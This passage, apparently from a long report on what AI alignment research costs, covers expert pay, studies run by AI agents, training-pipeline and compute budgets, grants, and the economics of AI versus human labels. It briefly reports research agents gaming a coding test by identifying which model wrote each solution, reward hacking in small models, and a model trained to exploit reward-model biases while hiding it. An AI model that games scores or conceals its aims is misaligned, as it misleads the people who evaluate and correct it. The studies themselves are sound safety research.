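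Replacing these participants with experts at $150 an hour would raise the total pay to $112,500. Some oversight questions may require experts. In two experiments, *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that extra assistance gave human judges no overall advantage over simply consulting a model, and it noted how hard it is for a person and a model together to outperform a model that is already very accurate. As models improve, ordinary participants will be able to catch fewer of the models' mistakes, so studies of careful oversight are likely to need more expensive participants.

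Projects that need experts for weeks or months are more expensive still. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), which is not an alignment study, had researchers carry out ideas from either people or language models. They earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus and had three months to finish. Of the 66 who started, 43 finished. If each finisher worked 100 hours, their pay would total about $112,000. Participants could also keep and publish their projects, so $20 an hour probably understates what experts would charge for work with no other benefit to them.

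### Studies that AI agents carry out

AI agents can now replace part of this expert time. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to find ways to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. They scored each method by the share of a performance gap it closed, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four existing methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

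The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in compute and API calls, or $22 per agent-hour. At $150 an hour and eight hours a day, the two researchers' week would have cost about $17,000. The agents achieved much more for a similar amount of money.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents to look for training methods that reduce ten common faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, used it to train a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes, and tried again after seeing the model's score. API calls cost about $4 per agent-hour, so the agents cost at most $960 per fault. Training models with the 150 or so methods they tried would add about $150 in GPU time.

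For comparison, 28 researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. Their time cost up to $34,000, about three times the cost of the agents and their training runs for all ten faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, but the agents could revise their methods and the people could not. The best of 150 noisy scores also tends to be an overestimate. The results are therefore stronger evidence that agents can do trial and error cheaply than that they have better ideas.

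Agents also need a reliable score, and people have to build it. Neither the $4 nor the $22 includes this work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner validated several benchmarks for each fault and found that a method optimised against only one did not generalise. Wen and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts from their coding test, but their agents worked out which model had written each solution and used that to guess whether it was correct. Both teams conclude that automation suits problems with measurable outcomes, and Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from running experiments to designing evaluations.

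### From one pipeline to a new recipe

Some alignment questions concern all of post-training, such as whether a fault from SFT persists through reinforcement learning. Siri's *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes how the company Pluralis ran a full pipeline on a single machine with eight A100s, which took one researcher a matter of weeks. The introduction mentions a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but the set-up and results describe the 1-billion-parameter version.

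Siri gives no price, but its token count allows an estimate. The first stage continued pretraining on about 35 billion tokens, four times over. At six operations per parameter per token and 30% utilisation, this would take about 2,500 A100-hours, or $5,000. Siri says in its conclusion that reinforcement learning took longer than the other three stages together, which would bring the total to more than $10,000. But it earlier calls the first stage the most time-consuming, so the total could be lower.

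Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on school mathematics from 37% to as much as 72%. Preference training needed a second copy of the model in memory, so to fit the hardware, Siri reduced the maximum length from about 24,000 tokens to 8,192 and removed the longer examples. Scores on difficult science questions then fell from 27% to 21% when the model reasoned before answering. Siri thinks the missing examples may have distorted the comparison between stages. A small group may therefore be able to afford every stage but still be unable to test the recipe it planned.

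Siri mostly followed a published recipe, and inventing one costs far more. Manning's *Appendix C. Practical Issues*, part of Lambert's book on RLHF, says that developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few training runs. The Tülu 3 team ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on models of about 7 billion parameters. For Olmo 3's post-training stages, the multiple was 12 to 35. At 10 to 100 times, a pipeline that costs $10,000 to reproduce might have cost $100,000 to $1 million to invent.

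An alignment researcher can often change just one part of an existing recipe. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes an academic project on preference pairs that later influenced Olmo 3. The standard recipe sampled answers from 22 models and used GPT-4o to judge them. The project used only two small Qwen models and assumed that the larger one's answer was better, which removed the cost of labelling. Geng and Lambert's explanation is that DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so neither has to be excellent.

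### The ladder

The table lists these costs from lowest to highest. "GPU" marks costs converted from GPU-hours at $2 each, and the Olmo 3 figures use Ai2's measurements.

| Cost | Study | Design | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.64 per run | Prime Intellect | Reward hacking in a 1B model | GPU time for sampling and updates |
| $160 (GPU) | *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* | Estimate for 100 fine-tuning runs on a 7B model | Updates |
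| $1,200 (GPU) | *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* | Finding features inside models | Training auxiliary networks |
| Up to $2,000 (GPU) | *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* | Preventing emergent misalignment | Fine-tuning and evaluation |
| $2,300–2,800 (GPU, plus assumed API prices) | *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | Comparing two ways to find features | Training, then AI labels |
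| $3,000 (GPU) | *fmxcoders* | Finding features across layers | Training auxiliary networks |
| $3,737 | *Human Values Matter* | Simulated communities of agents | API calls |
| $5,000 to over $10,000 (GPU) | Siri | Full pipeline for a 1B model | Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning |
| $11,000–15,000 | *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* | Proposed study with 750 people | Participants' pay |
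| $18,000 | Wen and colleagues | Nine AI agents on one research problem | Agents' compute and API calls |
| Up to $34,000 | Chen, Wen and Kirchner | Ideas from 28 safety researchers | Experts' time |
| $192,000 (GPU) | Olmo 3 32B Think | One final reinforcement-learning run | Sampling |
| $2.8 million (GPU) | Olmo 3 | All reinforcement learning, with development | Repeated trials, mostly sampling |

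Company projects can cost more, as in Lambert's guess for Llama 3.1 in Interconnects. More important questions do not necessarily cost more to study. For studies that cost between about $10,000 and $100,000, the main expense is often people or agents used in their place, and above that it is sampling.

### GPUs, grants and credits

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. About 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Four GPUs running all year provide about 35,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $70,000 to rent. Those hours are enough for many of the studies in the table, if the GPUs are modern and nobody else needs them.

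| Work | GPU-hours | Time on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing emergent misalignment | 1,000 | 10 days |
| Finding features across layers | 1,500 | 16 days |
| Full pipeline for a 1B model, at 5,000 hours | 5,000 | 52 days |
| One final run for Olmo 3 32B Think | 95,900 | 2.7 years |
| All reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 | 1,413,000 | 40 years |

The last two rows only indicate scale, because four 80-gigabyte GPUs don't have enough memory to update a 32-billion-parameter model in the standard way.

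Published research gives a mixed picture of how much compute matters. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 6,517 papers and surveyed 229 first authors for *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. They found that computing resources correlated with citations and national funding, but not strongly with whether the researchers worked in universities or industry. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases its conclusion on papers from leading language-processing conferences. Because both studies looked at published papers, they can't count the experiments that researchers never attempted because they lacked GPUs.

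Grants are large compared with most of the costs in the table. One of the main public sources of money for this work is the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute launched in 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. The institute says the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. That is an average of about £450,000, or $600,000 at the exchange rate implied by *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026). A grant of that size would cover three final runs like Olmo 3 32B Think's if it paid for nothing else, or several researchers' salaries and hundreds of small experiments.

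The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists typical awards of £50,000 to £1 million and allows for larger ones. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the project, and Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) describes £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services. If 60 projects shared the credits equally, each would receive about £83,000, enough for about 56,000 GPU-hours at $2 an hour.

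The UK AI Security Institute funded about 7% of applications in its first round of grants. It received over 800 applications from 466 institutions, invited 101 full proposals and announced 60 grantees. Cummings reported in March 2026 that a second round was due that summer, with awards again between £50,000 and £1 million. The institute's Challenge Fund for AI security has made smaller grants, of up to £200,000 each from a total of £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

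Other programmes offer access instead of cash. *After the Award* (2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI schemes for researchers, Google Cloud credits through Stanford, and the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government pilot that shares computing and other resources. The paper's subtitle refers to an "authorization gap", and it cites university AI policies and company terms of service. Researchers who win credits may still be unable to use them if their institution has not approved it.

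Hosted training services let researchers train models without owning or managing GPUs. In May 2026, Prime Intellect began offering free reinforcement-learning runs on its 1-billion-parameter test model to people who publicly share an experiment on reward hacking. It also offered more than $5,000 in prize credits. This helps researchers with no budget but limits them to the provider's model and topic.

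Fellowships at AI labs can provide both money and access. The Anthropic Fellows Program supported both of the agent studies. The researchers also tried some of their methods on Anthropic's own models, which few outside grants could have paid for them to do.

### Access that money does not buy

Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some supervised training related to alignment but not most of the alignment training in the released model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% in automated behavioural tests, compared with 72% for the released version. The best dataset had only about 2,400 examples, so the materials were cheap. But the experiment depended on access to an unreleased model, which researchers could not have bought with cloud credits.

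Training data can be just as important. When Geng and Lambert's colleagues were developing Olmo 3, their models sometimes introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. The models also did better in tests of hallucination while seeming to hallucinate more in use. The team traced the second problem to a bias towards length. Outsiders could notice the same problems in a commercial model, but would struggle to find the cause without its training data.

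An outside group can hire annotators at market prices to compare answers. But if it doesn't know what instructions the lab gave its own annotators, it can't tell whether a fault came from those instructions, careless work or later training, however many labels it buys.

Logs of real training runs are also scarce. Prime Intellect notes that much of what researchers know about reward hacking comes from reports written after someone noticed a problem in a deployed model. By then, the most useful evidence may be in rollouts from weeks earlier.

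Companies could remove some of these barriers at little cost. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models usually learn their intended task before they become misaligned, so stopping training early often avoids the problem and keeps over 90% of task performance. This requires saved versions from partway through training, which closed fine-tuning services may not provide. On such services, lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of task performance. The paper recommends that providers give users access to the saved versions.

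Ai2's open models help because researchers can study their data and training stages. But researchers can't use them to learn what happened in the training of Claude or ChatGPT.

### Do costs confine alignment research to frontier labs?

The strongest evidence that cost limits alignment studies comes from long reinforcement-learning runs. To test a remedy properly, researchers need to compare runs with and without it, and to repeat each version because results vary by chance. Three runs of each version at the scale of Olmo 3 32B Think would cost about $1.15 million. That is most of the Alignment Project's usual maximum grant, and it doesn't include salaries.

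Failed attempts add to the cost, because a researcher who wants to study a fix for a fault must first produce the fault, and may pay for many training runs without succeeding. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable scoring program. The group tried many variations of reinforcement learning on models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, and got barely any reward hacking. Some faults might also appear only when agents work for days. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, whose training runs lasted 30 minutes, warn that alignment research on such faults could advance more slowly than AI capabilities.

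Engineering demands can also limit which training methods researchers are able to study. Anthropic describes an open replication of an experiment that had used reinforcement learning to train a model to exploit its reward model's biases and hide this aim. The replication used DPO instead, because reinforcement learning can need complex infrastructure with little open-source support.

Controlled reinforcement learning is not always expensive. The successful runs for CantoneseLLM v2's 8-billion-parameter model took about 441 GPU-hours. Six runs of that length would cost around $5,300 and keep four GPUs busy for four weeks. Fine-tuning and interpretability studies cost even less, and with open models and cheap AI labels, a single researcher can afford many of them. Geng and Lambert's example is particularly encouraging because an academic idea that needed no human or AI labels later influenced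 a major open model.

The claim is therefore wrong about alignment research in general. It holds much better for controlled experiments with long rollouts on large models, where even a well-funded academic group could afford only a few runs. Outside groups can do a lot of cheaper research, but its value depends on whether the findings apply to the models that companies release.

### Whether small-model findings carry over

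Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested their agents' best methods on models up to 4.7 times as large as the originals, with up to roughly 30 billion parameters, and the improvements largely held. In separate week-long searches, agents also reduced all ten faults together in models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, but they developed those methods directly on the larger models.

Testing only small models might make a training method look safe when it would cause emergent misalignment in a large one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Size and severity had a correlation of 0.67, so size accounted for a little under half of the variation.

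Checking this need not cost much. If cost rises in proportion to model size, the fine-tuning run that cost $1.60 on a 7-billion-parameter model would cost about $46 on a 200-billion-parameter model. But the larger model's weights take up 400 gigabytes at the usual precision, more than four 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. The typical academic in the 2024 survey would lack the hardware to run it at that precision, though renting a larger machine for a few hours would cost less than many conference fees.

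Results can also change between models that are close in size. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the 1-billion-parameter Llama began reward hacking at step 51 instead of step 64 when a prompt told it that it could optimise for any scoring pattern. The 3-billion-parameter version, given the same prompt, did not hack within 100 steps. A different prompt, telling the models not to write about metals, made both hack sooner. The company ran only one of its six kinds of experiment on the larger model, so it is unclear how many of its other findings would hold for that model.

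Results can also differ between model families. EleutherAI trained Qwen and GPT-OSS models on one set of exploits and tested them on others. The Qwen models hacked significantly more often only when prompted to, while the GPT-OSS models did so with or without such a prompt. A result from several sizes of Qwen might therefore be weak evidence about another company's model.

Small experiments are most persuasive when they show that a fault is possible or explain a mechanism that researchers can look for elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about how often the fault occurs in larger models, and weaker still when they find no fault. Their evidence for methods of fixing faults is between these in strength, since a method may work well but depend on details of the original model and data.

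Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by only half a point, which was within the noise. The method relied on the base model having clear preferences between answers, and those preferences were too weak on Anthropic's production data. The researchers suspect a better way of eliciting them might have worked. An outside group could have found the original method for about $18,000, but would have needed Anthropic's help to learn that the method failed in production.

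## When cheap labels should displace careful ones: the economic argument

AI labels now cost so little that even a small research group can buy thousands, so developers have to decide how much human judgement is still worth paying for. Economists say a cheap input "crowds out" an expensive one when buyers stop using the latter. Applied to human oversight, the phrase could mean any of several changes, and one can happen without the others.

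### Hours, budget share and tasks

Crowding out can mean that people spend fewer hours judging what models do, that human judgement takes a smaller share of the budget, or that people work the same hours on different tasks.

Suppose a lab spends half of a $1 million budget on 10,000 hours of human review at $50 an hour. A year later the budget is $4 million, and the lab buys 20,000 hours at the same wage. Human review has fallen from 50% to 25% of the budget, but the hours have doubled. The budget share is therefore poor evidence of how much oversight takes place.

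Total hours can also be misleading. If reviewers switch from reading rollouts to writing instructions for LLM judges, their hours stay the same. Oversight may improve because one good instruction affects millions of labels, or it may get worse because nobody is reading the outputs where an unexpected fault would appear. The CantoneseLLM team, for example, caught its formatting problem only by reading outputs. For safety, the important measure is how many hours go to slow, informed judgement and what those hours cover.

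### Substitution and scale

Angrist (2017), in *Notes on Labor Demand*, separates two decisions that determine how much labour companies use. Companies choose the cheapest way to produce a given amount, and customers decide how much to buy at the resulting price. Cheaper AI labels affect both. Developers use more AI labels and fewer human ones for the same amount of training (the substitution effect), and they do more training because it costs less (the scale effect). Each extra project may need people to design the scoring, check the judge and investigate odd results.

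Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, gives a formula for the combined effect when a company uses labour and capital. With AI labels in place of capital, a 1% fall in their price changes human hours by about

(1 − m)(η − σ) per cent.

Here m is human labour's share of costs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly buyers change their mix of inputs when relative prices change. The elasticity of demand, η, measures how strongly the total amount of work grows as that work becomes cheaper. Human hours rise if η is larger than σ and fall if it is smaller. The formula assumes competitive markets, enough available workers, and production in which doubling every input doubles the output.

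The same model applies to large price falls if σ and η stay constant. If cheaper AI labels reduce the cost of a unit of work to a fraction c of its old level, human hours are multiplied by c^(σ−η) and the human share of costs by c^(σ−1). The table shows what happens when the unit cost halves.

| σ | η | Human hours | Human share of costs | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −75% | −75% | Unchanged |
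| 1.5 | 2 | +41% | −29% | +100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | +41% | +41% | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −19% | +41% | −43% |

Hours and budget share can move in opposite directions. A team that always spends its whole budget has an η of 1, so its human hours rise only if σ is below 1. A team that needs a fixed amount of work has an η of 0, and its human hours can only fall.

The value of σ probably varies a lot between tasks. An LLM judge is a close substitute for a worker who quickly picks the more pleasant of two answers, but a much weaker one for a researcher who works out why rewards are rising while outputs get worse. The older evidence that Hamermesh surveyed fits this distinction. Demand for labour was more sensitive to wages when workers had less general education and training, and skilled labour tended to complement machinery. But the machines in those studies did not exercise judgement. As models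 get better at expert review, σ could rise for experts too.

Higher demand also may not produce more hours of expert work. If few people have the expertise, their pay will rise instead. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe human verification as the scarce complement to cheap machine output. They warn that its supply could shrink, since people become experts partly by doing routine work that companies now automate. Their model is theoretical and does not measure this effect. The effect may matter less for labelling than for other jobs, because vendors such as Mercor hire doctors and lawyers who learned their profession elsewhere.

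### Bias, variance and the size of the budget

Whether developers should switch to AI labels depends on how those labels go wrong. Suppose a lab estimates how often a model misbehaves by averaging n independent yes-or-no labels. If the labels have a bias b, meaning a systematic error in one direction, and a variance s², then

expected squared error = b² + s²/n.

Buying more labels reduces only random error, because random mistakes cancel out. A judge that consistently mislabels blunt outputs as hostile will keep doing so however many outputs it scores.

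This example uses s² = 0.25, the highest variance that a yes-or-no label can have. Human labels cost $1.30 and have no bias, while AI labels cost about $0.01 and have a bias of 5 percentage points. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) used these prices to compare equal budgets. The table shows the square root of the expected squared error, in percentage points.

| Budget | Human labels | Human error | AI labels | AI error |
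|---|---|---|---|---|
| $13 | 10 | 15.8 | 1,300 | 5.2 |
| $130 | 100 | 5.0 | 13,000 | 5.0 |
| $1,300 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 130,000 | 5.0 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 1,300,000 | 5.0 |

The two kinds of label are equally accurate at a budget of

s² × (human price − AI price) ÷ b²,

which is $129 here. If the AI bias were only 1 point, human labels would become the better purchase at about $3,200. If each human label took an expert and cost $100, the figure would be about $10,000 with a 5-point bias and $250,000 with a 1-point bias. A team screening dozens of training runs for gross failures should therefore use AI labels. A team whose decision to release a model depends on a difference of 2 points should not rely on them alone.

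Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge whose verdicts are right 95% of the time can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 5 points. The bias depends on the model under test. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of good outputs and misses 10% of bad ones. If a model misbehaves half the time, the judge flags 47.5% of its outputs. If it misbehaves 10% of the time, the judge flags 13.5%, and at 1% it flags 5.9%. A developer who cut misbehaviour from 10% to 1% would see the measured rate fall by only a little more than half.

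These differences can change which model looks best. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to judge ten leading models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The judge itself answered 79% of the questions correctly, but its labels greatly changed the models' ranking.

### Biased people

Human labels have biases too. In checks by Banerjee and colleagues, two annotators agreed on 80% of comparisons between helpful answers and only 60% of comparisons between summaries. Some of this disagreement may be random, in which case more labels will average it out. Shared mistakes are more serious because averaging doesn't remove them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains that people tend to answer "no" more often when positive cases are rare, so they miss more of them. Subtle faults are also rare in a well-behaved model, so annotators can miss them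 for the same reason, and models trained on their labels can inherit the bias.

If human labels in the earlier example had a bias of 3 points, their error at $1,300 would be 3.4 points instead of 1.6, and spending more would never bring it below 3. They would become more accurate than AI labels at a budget of about $200. If human labels were as biased as AI labels, the AI labels would be better at every budget because they are cheaper.

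A developer who pays for expertise and time is therefore mainly paying for lower bias. But careful labels are too expensive to buy in large numbers. At $100 each, $1,300 buys 13, and the average of 13 unbiased labels has an error of 14 points. At that budget, careful labels alone would be a worse purchase than biased AI labels.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

A developer can combine the two. In prediction-powered inference, an AI judge labels a large sample while people label a small one, and the small sample serves to measure the judge's bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

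average AI label in the large sample − average of (AI label − human label) in the small sample.

Suppose a judge flags 14% of 100,000 outputs. People check another 500 from the same source and flag 9% of them, while the judge flags 15% of those 500. The judge overstates the rate by 6 points, so the corrected estimate is 14 − 6 = 8%. If the human labels are unbiased, so is the estimate, even with a very biased judge. With n outputs in the small sample and N in the large one, its variance is

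variance of (AI label − human label) ÷ n + variance of AI labels ÷ N.

The second term is tiny when N is large. The first is small if the judge's errors vary little from one output to the next, as they do when the judge rarely disagrees with people. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that under these conditions the method gives a narrower confidence interval than the human labels alone.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how many outputs people should check. In their set-up, the judge labels every output and people check a random share of them. The best share is

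√[(AI price ÷ human price) × D ÷ (V − D)],

where V is the variance of the human labels and D is the average squared difference between AI and human labels. For yes-or-no labels, D is simply how often the two disagree. The table takes a human price of $1.30, V = 0.25 and disagreement on 10% of outputs.

| AI price | Share people check | Human labels in a $1,300 budget | Error at $1,300, in points | Human labels needed for a 1.6-point error |
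|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI labels | 100% | 1,000 | 1.6 | 1,000 |
| $0.10 | 23% | 750 | 1.3 | 540 |
| $0.01 | 7% | 900 | 1.1 | 440 |
| $0.001 | 2% | 970 | 1.0 | 410 |

With a fixed budget, AI labels at 10 cents each displace a quarter of the human labels. If the price falls further, most of those human labels come back, because the AI labels take up less of the budget. With a fixed accuracy target, every fall in price reduces the number of human labels needed. Human and AI labels are complements in the sense that a few human labels make a huge number of biased AI labels usable, but that doesn't guarantee more human work. A lab that needs 440 human labels instead of 1,000 to measure each kind of misbehaviour must measure more than twice as many kinds before its total human labelling rises.

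The 2025 paper also describes a policy that sends people the outputs the judge is most likely to get wrong. The policy saves the most when some outputs are much harder to judge than others. It moves human hours from easy cases to difficult ones, which is a desirable displacement. But it needs a good estimate of the judge's uncertainty. It must also give every output some chance of human review, or people will never see the faults that the judge misses with high confidence.

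### When the correction fails

The method saves little when the AI judge predicts human labels poorly. In that case, a tuned version gives the AI labels less weight by multiplying them by a factor λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. A rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) is that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction R², the square of the correlation between human and AI labels, so a correlation of 0.8 saves about 64% of them.

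Developers have to estimate the right λ from the same small human sample, and with too few labels the result can be worse than using human labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, the tuned method beats human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. That threshold is 0.33 with 11 human labels and 0.1 with 102.

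Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Developers testing their most capable model may have no stronger judge, so they will still need substantial human labeling.

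Cheap labels also help less when the fault is rare. The judge described earlier wrongly flags 5% of good outputs and misses 10% of bad ones. If the true rate of misbehaviour is 1%, it disagrees with accurate human labels on about 5% of outputs, while the variance of those labels is only 0.0099. D is then larger than V, so the formula for the best share no longer applies, and Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that people should label everything. The tuned version could still save about 13% of the human labels, but that is little help if people must check thousands of outputs to find enough examples of the fault.

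The basic method assumes that both samples come from the same source. Post-training often breaks this assumption, because the human labels are for last month's model and the judge may make different errors on this month's. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) gives an example with a program that classifies pictures of clothing. When the program also had to handle pictures rotated by 20 degrees, no number of labels for upright pictures alone was enough to estimate its errors to the required accuracy, but labelling some of both kinds was enough.

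Papers disagree about how serious this is for LLM judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) presents a related correction that stays unbiased when the mix of test cases changes, if the judge meets an assumption the paper calls mild and realistic. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch between the responses people checked and those being tested can introduce bias that its own diagnostics would miss. The disagreement is about whether a judge's error rates stay the same from one set of responses to another. They could change, for example, if a new model writes more persuasively.

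Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge towards the human labels, even when those labels are wrong. If hurried annotators overlook a subtle fault that the judge catches, the method counts the judge's correct verdicts as errors and subtracts them. It therefore increases the value of careful labels in particular. It also estimates only an average, so a developer can use it to learn that about 1 in 1,000 rollouts contains sabotage, but not which ones.

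### Effort goes where it is measured

All of this assumes that someone in the organisation wants the most accurate answer for the money. Employees and contractors may have other incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides attention between a task that the employer can measure and another that it can't. Pay consists of

fixed wage + α × measured output.

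In the model, people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and divide it as the employer asks. If α, the rate of pay for the measured task, is above zero, every minute on the unmeasured task costs the worker money, so all the effort moves to the measured one. When the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best with an α of zero, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare this to the objection that paying teachers by test scores would lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

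Labelling work is measured by how quickly and cheaply it produces judgements, not by how carefully someone looks for subtle faults. A late batch of labels is obvious, but a missed fault leaves no record unless somebody finds it later. Managers have a similar incentive to neglect careful review when their performance reviews depend on costs or benchmark scores. Cheap AI labels strengthen that incentive, because the $150 that pays for an hour of an expert's time would also buy 15,000 AI labels. The expert may find nothing in that hour, while the labels appear in the team's results. Managers could therefore cut careful review even where the bias of AI labels makes it worth keeping.

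Holmstrom and Milgrom propose putting the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the others into another, so that the employer can reward output in the first and pay a fixed wage in the second. Cheap AI labels could make this easier. If models take over the routine comparisons, the remaining reviewers no longer have quotas that compete with careful reading. Employers could also partly measure reviewers' vigilance by planting known faults among the outputs, but reviewers might then concentrate on the kinds of fault that get planted.

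The model is deliberately simple. It leaves out that many reviewers care about finding faults whatever their contracts reward, and that labs can set aside time for this work. It explains why displacement might go too far, but only evidence of what labs have done can show whether it has.

### Whether competition and liability protect careful work

One reply is that developers have good reason to pay for careful checking, because unreliable models lose customers and invite lawsuits. Catalini and colleagues make part of this argument. As AI makes work cheap to produce, they expect companies to compete on whether they can verify the results and accept responsibility for them. They also expect companies to hire expert reviewers where failures are expensive, as in healthcare, finance and defence.

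In the same model, this protection weakens when a company bears only part of the harm. It stops paying for checks once another dollar of checking would save it less than a dollar, which is too early. Suppose $1 million of expert review would prevent $3 million of expected harm. A company that would pay half of the damages would save $1.5 million and buy the review, but one that would pay a fifth would save only $600,000 and wouldn't buy it. Checking by one company can also benefit others, for example through better tools and shared knowledge of faults, which gives each company a further reason to leave the work to its rivals.

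Competition helps only if customers can tell a carefully checked model from one that merely seems reliable. If they can't, the cheaper product may win. Using one AI model to check another can make this worse. Catalini and colleagues expect models with shared weaknesses to miss the same faults, and expect the models' agreement to create false confidence.

Competition and liability should therefore work best for faults that customers notice soon and can trace to the model, such as code that deletes a company's files. They give developers less reason to check whether a model slightly flatters its users or behaves well only when it detects a test. Customers may never notice those faults, and finding them takes slow, expert attention, which is also the hardest kind to measure and reward.

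## Experiments that spend the same budget on human or AI labels

Whether AI labels are worth buying depends on how biased they are, which only experiments can measure. For ordinary preferences, Banerjee and colleagues spent the same amount on human data as on synthetic data with AI labels, then compared the resulting models. They used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) and two tasks, answering users helpfully and summarising Reddit posts. They trained each model with SFT on the preferred answers, then with DPO on the preference pairs.

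The human pairs came from public datasets and were assumed to cost $1.30 each. For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model generated the prompts and both candidate answers, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model chose between them. A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summarisation pairs |
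|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | – | – |

The researchers tried spending $13,000 on human data because a few hundred examples are too few to train on properly. They did not spend that much on synthetic data alone.

### What the money bought

An LLM judge scored each model by comparing the model's answers on 2,048 test prompts with reference answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the model's answer.

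Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where the researchers tried both. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars for helpfulness and the first $100 for summarisation. Further spending helped little and sometimes hurt. When the synthetic budget reached $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The researchers suspect that extra pairs added little new information because they all came from the same small generator and the same judge.

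Human data improved the models much more slowly than synthetic data. The best human source for helpfulness was HelpSteer3, in which annotators followed written guidelines. With up to $1,000 of this data, models stayed close to their untrained level. With $13,000, Llama and Qwen did better than with any amount of synthetic data, but Olmo did not.

On summarisation, models trained on human data never matched those trained on synthetic data. Llama's win rate was 59% with $13,000 of human data, while its best with synthetic data was 72%. Small amounts of human data made Qwen worse. Its win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human pairs, and it took about 6,000 pairs, which cost $7,800, to return to 41%.

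Training on one source of human labels, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, left all three models below their untrained level. The dataset counts a Reddit comment as preferred if it scored higher than an earlier comment on the same post. Jokes and visibility also raise Reddit scores, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that anyone judged the comment more helpful.

Splitting the budget between human and synthetic pairs nearly always did worse than using the better source alone. The researchers spent 95–99% of $13,000 on human pairs and the rest on synthetic ones. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that even the 99% split bought more of them for helpfulness (about 12,700) than human pairs (9,900). Llama's win rate on summaries was 52–56% with mixed data, lower than with either source alone. The $130 of synthetic pairs in the 99% split would have been enough on its own for most of the possible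 improvement in summarisation, so adding the human pairs seems to have undone some of it.

### What a cheap label consists of

Writing the synthetic text cost almost nothing. Nearly the whole bill went on judging it.

| | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts and answers | $15.56 | $12.64 |
| Judging | $1,052.67 | $2,111.78 |
| Total | $1,068.23 | $2,124.42 |
| Judging's share | 98.5% | 99.4% |
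| Cost per pair | 1.02 cents | 1.94 cents |
| Cost per pair with one vote | 0.05 cents | 0.07 cents |

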